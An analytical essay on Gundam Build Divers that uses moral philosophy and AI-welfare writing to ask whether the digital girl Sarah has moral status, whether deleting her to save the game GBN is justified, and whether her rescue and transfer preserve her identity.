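The Game Master considers Sarah a fault in his system, while Riku considers her a friend. They disagree about whether she has moral status, meaning that her interests count for their own sake and that harming her needs a justification even if nobody would miss her. Being alive isn't enough for moral status, since grass is alive and mowing it needs no moral justification. The administrators' term for her, "Electronic Life Diver", therefore doesn't establish that she has it.

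### Whether Sarah counts

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that anyone who gives one being less moral consideration than another should be able to point to a relevant difference between them. To justify giving Sarah less consideration than Momoka, the Game Master could point out that Sarah has no human body and formed from stray data, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think that only a being's psychology and social relationships bear directly on its moral status. They imagine artificial people who live among humans when nobody, not even the artificial people, knows what they are. They argue that it would be a cruel mistake to lower these people's moral status when the truth came out, which is roughly what the administrators do to Sarah in episode 20.

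The Game Master could also point out that Sarah is breaking the game and Momoka isn't. This difference affects what others may do to protect themselves, but not whether Sarah has moral status. A patient with a dangerous infection puts a whole ward at risk and still matters as much as everyone else in it.

The test helps Sarah only if her mind is enough like Momoka's. One widely accepted ground for moral status is sentience, which *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) defines as having experiences that feel good or bad. Sarah behaves as if she has such experiences. Ms. Tori also attributes her growth to new emotions and memories, but the administrators can measure only her data, and the data of a program that merely keeps a log grows too. For artificial minds, Long and colleagues would give less weight to behaviour and more to how the system works inside. Ms. Tori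 is best placed to examine this, but she has only a theory of where Sarah's data came from and no test of whether Sarah feels anything. The writers mostly ask viewers to assume that she does.

Sarah's behavior gives stronger evidence that she is an agent than that she is conscious. Long and colleagues distinguish three levels of agency. An intentional agent acts on beliefs and desires, a reflective agent can also endorse or reject her own desires, and a rational agent can judge whether they are justified and act on principle. Sarah runs away in episode 21 because of what she believes about herself, and her fear of seeming weird requires some idea of how other people think. In episode 22 she probably weighs her own life against the survival of GBN, which would be reasoning at the third and most demanding level. However, agency is a more disputed basis for moral status than consciousness, because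 philosophers disagree about whether agency is enough without consciousness.

Sarah's friendships may add to the reasons not to delete her, since Riku and Momoka owe her a loyalty that strangers don't, but they can hardly be the whole basis of her moral status. She had no friends when Riku found her unconscious in episode 1, and if she could suffer, deleting her then would also have been wrong.

Suppose the Game Master is unsure whether Sarah has moral status. Long and colleagues give an example of how to reason under this kind of uncertainty. If there is a 30–50% chance that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and a 30–50% chance that a particular system is conscious if so, then the chance that it is conscious is 9–25%. Even 9% is a high risk of erasing someone conscious. But Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, points out that treating a doubtful case as a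 person may mean sacrificing real human interests, here those of the players, for something that has no interests worth the sacrifice. Still, the Game Master has no qualms about deleting Sarah, which would make sense only if he were nearly certain that she has no moral status.

The Game Master's job may also give him special duties to Sarah. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the manager of a simulated world to a god, who should make sure that any conscious inhabitants don't suffer needlessly. They mainly discuss deliberate creators, and nobody meant to create Sarah, but the Game Master still controls the only world she can live in. He also can't argue that because she owes her existence to GBN, she has no complaint if GBN ends it. Schwitzgebel and Garza liken this argument to that of parents who kill their nine-year-old to afford a boat and say they would never have had him if they had known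 the cost. At the least, the Game Master should look hard for a way to spare Sarah before he orders the patch.

### Whether the administrators may kill an innocent threat

If Sarah has moral status, the administrators need a reason for killing her that doesn't depend on her having done wrong. Philosophers call someone like her an innocent threat. In *Refuting Otsukas MET*, Smith (2023) describes an innocent threat as someone whose presence endangers others but is involuntary, and who isn't responsible for it.

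The best-known defence of killing innocent threats comes from Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*. You are lying on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above you. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die. You can shift your awning so that he falls onto the road instead, which will kill him. Thomson thinks you may do it, for these reasons:

1. You have a right that he not kill you.
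2. If he lands on you he will violate that right, although he is not at fault and is only falling.
3. You can prevent this only by killing him.
4. In these circumstances, therefore, he has no right that you not kill him.

Thomson adds that a third party may shift the awning for you, and that the fat man is not permitted to fight back. If this argument applied to GBN, the Game Master could act on behalf of the players, and Sarah would have no right to resist. Presumably, her friends couldn't rightfully resist on her behalf either.

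Many philosophers reject the idea that someone can violate a right just by falling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), several of them object that a falling stone would then violate rights too. Thomson's defenders can answer that only moral agents have duties they can break. The encyclopedia's 2026 revision reports new work by David Clark supporting an account like hers.

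Michael Otsuka replied to Thomson in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994). He argued that you may not kill an innocent bystander to save your own life, and that you may not kill the falling man either, because he is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander is. Jeff McMahan reached the same conclusion independently that year, and he defends Otsuka's argument against Helen Frowe in *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018). Frowe thinks it is worse to use people than to remove a danger they present. On her definition of a bystander, killing one to save yourself means using them, while killing the falling man does not. Deleting Sarah would fall into her less objectionable category, since the administrators don't need Sarah for anything and would be just as happy if she vanished. McMahan answers with the case of a hiker who is innocently standing on a narrow bridge that you must cross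 to escape a murderer. Shaking her off the bridge would also only remove an obstacle, yet it seems plainly wrong.

Otsuka's argument rules out deleting Sarah even to save a life. Thomson's doesn't, but the falling man in her example will kill you, whereas Sarah will not kill any player, because the players wake up at home if GBN collapses. Thomson says you may not kill somebody to keep your wallet or hat, even if the thief is a villain, and for most Divers, losing GBN would be much more like losing property than losing their lives.

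Rommel's concern for disabled players is therefore the most important part of the case for deletion. Thomson would let you kill even a faultless attacker to save your legs. She is less sure about killing to save a left foot, and suggests that the attacker's fault might matter in that case. TV Tropes connects Rommel's point with Parviz, one of Hiroto's teammates in Re:Rise, who has used a wheelchair since a glider accident and can recover his love of flying only in GBN. If taking GBN from Parviz is like taking somebody's legs, the administrators have a serious argument.

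The comparison doesn't quite work, though. Losing GBN would be a real blow to Parviz, but it would not injure him further, and somebody could build another game, just as GBN replaced GP Duel. Thomson's argument also requires Sarah to be about to violate a right. Companies close online games that stop making money, and though players may be miserable about it, few would say the company had done something comparable to maiming them. If players have no right against the company that runs GBN to keep the game going, it is hard to see how they have one against a girl who lives there.

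The administrators could instead accept that Sarah keeps her right to life and argue that the good of saving GBN overrides it. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. The usual example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the good has to be much greater than the harm, and it is doubtful that any number of lost hobbies outweighs a life. This would change if there were other EL-Divers inside GBN, because its collapse would kill them too, but nobody in the first series knows of any.

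### Whether it matters that Sarah would die anyway

Some fans defend the patch by arguing that Sarah would die with GBN anyway. Foot discusses a similar case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Cave explorers with a stick of dynamite are trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit while the water rises. In one version his head is outside and he will survive if they leave him alone, but in the other his head is inside and he will drown with them. Blowing him up seems much easier to defend in the second version, because sparing him saves nobody.

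An English court faced a similar case in September 2000. Brooke (2015), who was one of the judges, recalls the facts in *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*. The twins are known as Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs were almost useless, and she lived on blood that Jodie's heart pumped. Separation would kill Mary at once, but without it both twins would die before they were a year old. The court allowed the operation. According to Kirby, in *Siamese Twins Case Presents Serious Legal Doubts*, the judges gave very different reasons, and Lord Justice Ward compared the operation to self-defence, imagining Jodie protesting that Mary was killing her.

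Mary's death would save her sister's life, while Sarah's would save a game. Mary also could not be saved, which matters even to philosophers who normally think it is wrong to kill innocent threats. McMahan allows a possible exception for somebody who would "unavoidably die soon in any case". This might seem to describe Sarah in episode 20, although she still has months to live and the patch would take them from her. It no longer does from episode 21, because Koichi has thought of a way to get her out.

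### Whether the rescue was worth the risk

Kyoya objects to the rescue because it may destroy GBN. An invented example helps show when he would be right. Let S be the value of saving Sarah, G the value of saving GBN, and p the chance that the transfer works. In this example, the patch is certain to save GBN, and a failed transfer loses both Sarah and GBN.

Deletion is then worth G. The rescue is worth p × (S + G), because it saves both if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The rescue is the better choice when p is greater than G/(S + G). It needs a better than even chance of working if Sarah and GBN are equally valuable, but only a better than one-in-four chance if Sarah is worth three times as much as GBN.

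Characters in the series say only that the chance of success is low, without giving a figure. If it were 10%, Sarah would have to be worth more than nine times as much as GBN to justify the attempt. Riku would probably say that she is, since he is comparing a person with a game. Parviz, who would bear some of the risk, might disagree. The transfer's success in episode 25 doesn't settle the argument, because an unjustified risk can still turn out well.

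Whether the rescue is worth attempting depends largely on what happens if the transfer fails. If the administrators could still apply the patch afterwards, failure would leave them no worse off than if they had deleted Sarah at the start. The rescue would then be worth G + pS, which is never less than G, and refusing to try it would make no sense. But it seems that a failure could destroy GBN, though it isn't certain to.

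Suppose there is a 90% chance that GBN survives a failed attempt and the administrators can still patch it. With the same 10% chance of success, Sarah would need to be worth only nine-tenths as much as GBN to justify the attempt, instead of nine times as much. Without this protection, she would need to be worth four times as much as GBN even if the chance of success doubled to 20%. Koichi and Tsukasa might therefore have won Kyoya over more easily by reducing the risk to GBN if the attempt failed than by making success more likely.

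In these sums, killing Sarah counts as no worse than failing to save her. Most people think killing is worse, which strengthens the case for the rescue. The sums also assume that the patch would save GBN for good. By the time of the sequel there are 87 EL-Divers, and if many of them had grown as Sarah did, the administrators would have had to delete one after another. A working Build Decal could help all of them. The Game Master could not have known this, but deletion was probably worth less than he thought.

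### Whether Sarah can settle it by agreeing to die

If Sarah told Kyoya in episode 22 that she was willing to be deleted, her willingness ought to carry some moral weight. People can give up their rights, and someone who freely chooses to die for others is in a very different position from someone they kill against her will.

Sarah may not have chosen deletion freely. Kyoya's side is holding her, most of GBN has been hunting her, and she has just learned that she is destroying the place where everyone she loves spends their time. She is also very young, with no memories from before episode 1. A good doctor would worry about a human patient who asked to die under that much pressure.

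In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza raise a related worry about artificial beings designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully. Nobody designed Sarah to be obliging, but if Ms. Tori is right that Sarah formed out of players' love for their Gunpla, her devotion to GBN may have been part of her from the start. Her devotion would still be her own, since humans don't choose what they first love either. But its origin would give the people who benefit from it a reason to be careful about accepting what she offers.

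Sarah seems to be offering to die so that GBN can survive, not because she wants to die. If GBN can survive without her death, she no longer has that reason. Her consent might permit the administrators to delete her as a last resort, but it doesn't oblige Riku to stop looking for another way. It should still matter to him, because he is risking GBN, which she was prepared to die to save. If she had refused the transfer because of that risk, his decision would have been much harder, but she runs to him instead.

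### Whether the Mobile Doll contains Sarah

The rescue succeeds only if the girl who wakes up in the Mobile Doll is Sarah. Computers commonly move a file by copying it and then deleting the original. If the Build Decal does this, a sceptic could say that Sarah died in GBN and that the girl in the Mobile Doll is a replica.

Derek Parfit discusses a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth scans a traveller's body and destroys it, and another machine builds an exact replica on Mars, which remembers the traveller's whole life. Parfit thinks the question of whether the traveller has survived is less important than it seems. He thinks what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that connect a person today with the same person last year. The replica has this continuity. On Parfit's view, Sarah also has what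 matters, since she leaves GBN with her memories and affections intact.

People who believe that survival requires the same body or brain will disagree about the traveller, but it is harder for them to disagree about Sarah, who had neither. Her closest equivalent to a brain was GBN's servers, and large online services routinely move data between machines. If such a move were fatal, Sarah might have died many times before anyone tried to rescue her.

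Parfit also considers a machine that leaves the original traveller alive. If the Build Decal had left one Sarah in GBN and put another in the Mobile Doll, both would remember Riku's pendant and have a claim to be her. The administrators could not have justified deleting the one in GBN by pointing to the other. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that killing one of several near-identical beings ten minutes after they split may be less of a tragedy than killing someone unique, but the two Sarahs would become less alike with every new experience.

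Copying would also have allowed a compromise in which the administrators stored Sarah's data outside GBN, applied the patch, and woke her when Koichi had a safe body ready. No one suggests this. Extracting her data may be the hard part, in which case storing her would have been as risky as the rescue.

### Whether the story makes it too easy

According to TV Tropes, many viewers guessed in episode 1 what Sarah was, because she had strange powers and no Gunpla, and were unimpressed when the series treated it as a shock nineteen episodes later. Many Western fans also thought that she and Riku had little character. A reviewer at Monkeys Fighting Robots thought episode 22 spent too long establishing that the Build Divers were outnumbered, and would have preferred less dialogue and more robot combat.

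The early guess may have helped the story. Viewers who made it spent nineteen episodes watching a digital being make friends, and had to decide whether they cared about her without a twist to prompt them. The complaint that she is dull is more damaging. Dull people have the same right to live as interesting ones, but Sarah spends so much of the series encouraging Riku that she shows few wishes that don't involve him or GBN, so viewers have less evidence that she has a mind of her own.

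She also looks like a sweet young girl. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn that appearance can mislead our sympathies, and give the example of ASIMO, a small Honda robot with big dark eyes. After seeing its show at Disneyland, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, although he was sure that it felt nothing. An ugly or boxy machine with real feelings might get no sympathy. If Sarah had the same mind but looked like a Guard Frame or a talking patch of corrupted scenery, her claim to live would be just as good. Riku might still have defended her, since he has no trouble befriending a wolf, but the audience would have found it harder to sympathize with her.

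The Build Decal makes the choice easier still because it arrives in time and works. Sarah lives, GBN survives, and nobody has to live with having chosen wrongly. In Re:Rise, by contrast, Hiroto's team fails to save a city. Anime News Network praised that episode for its "devastating loss" with no option to restart, and contrasted it with the sunny, peaceful Build series that came before. By then Hiroto has already lived for two years with Eve's death, the kind of loss that Riku avoided because of the Build Decal.
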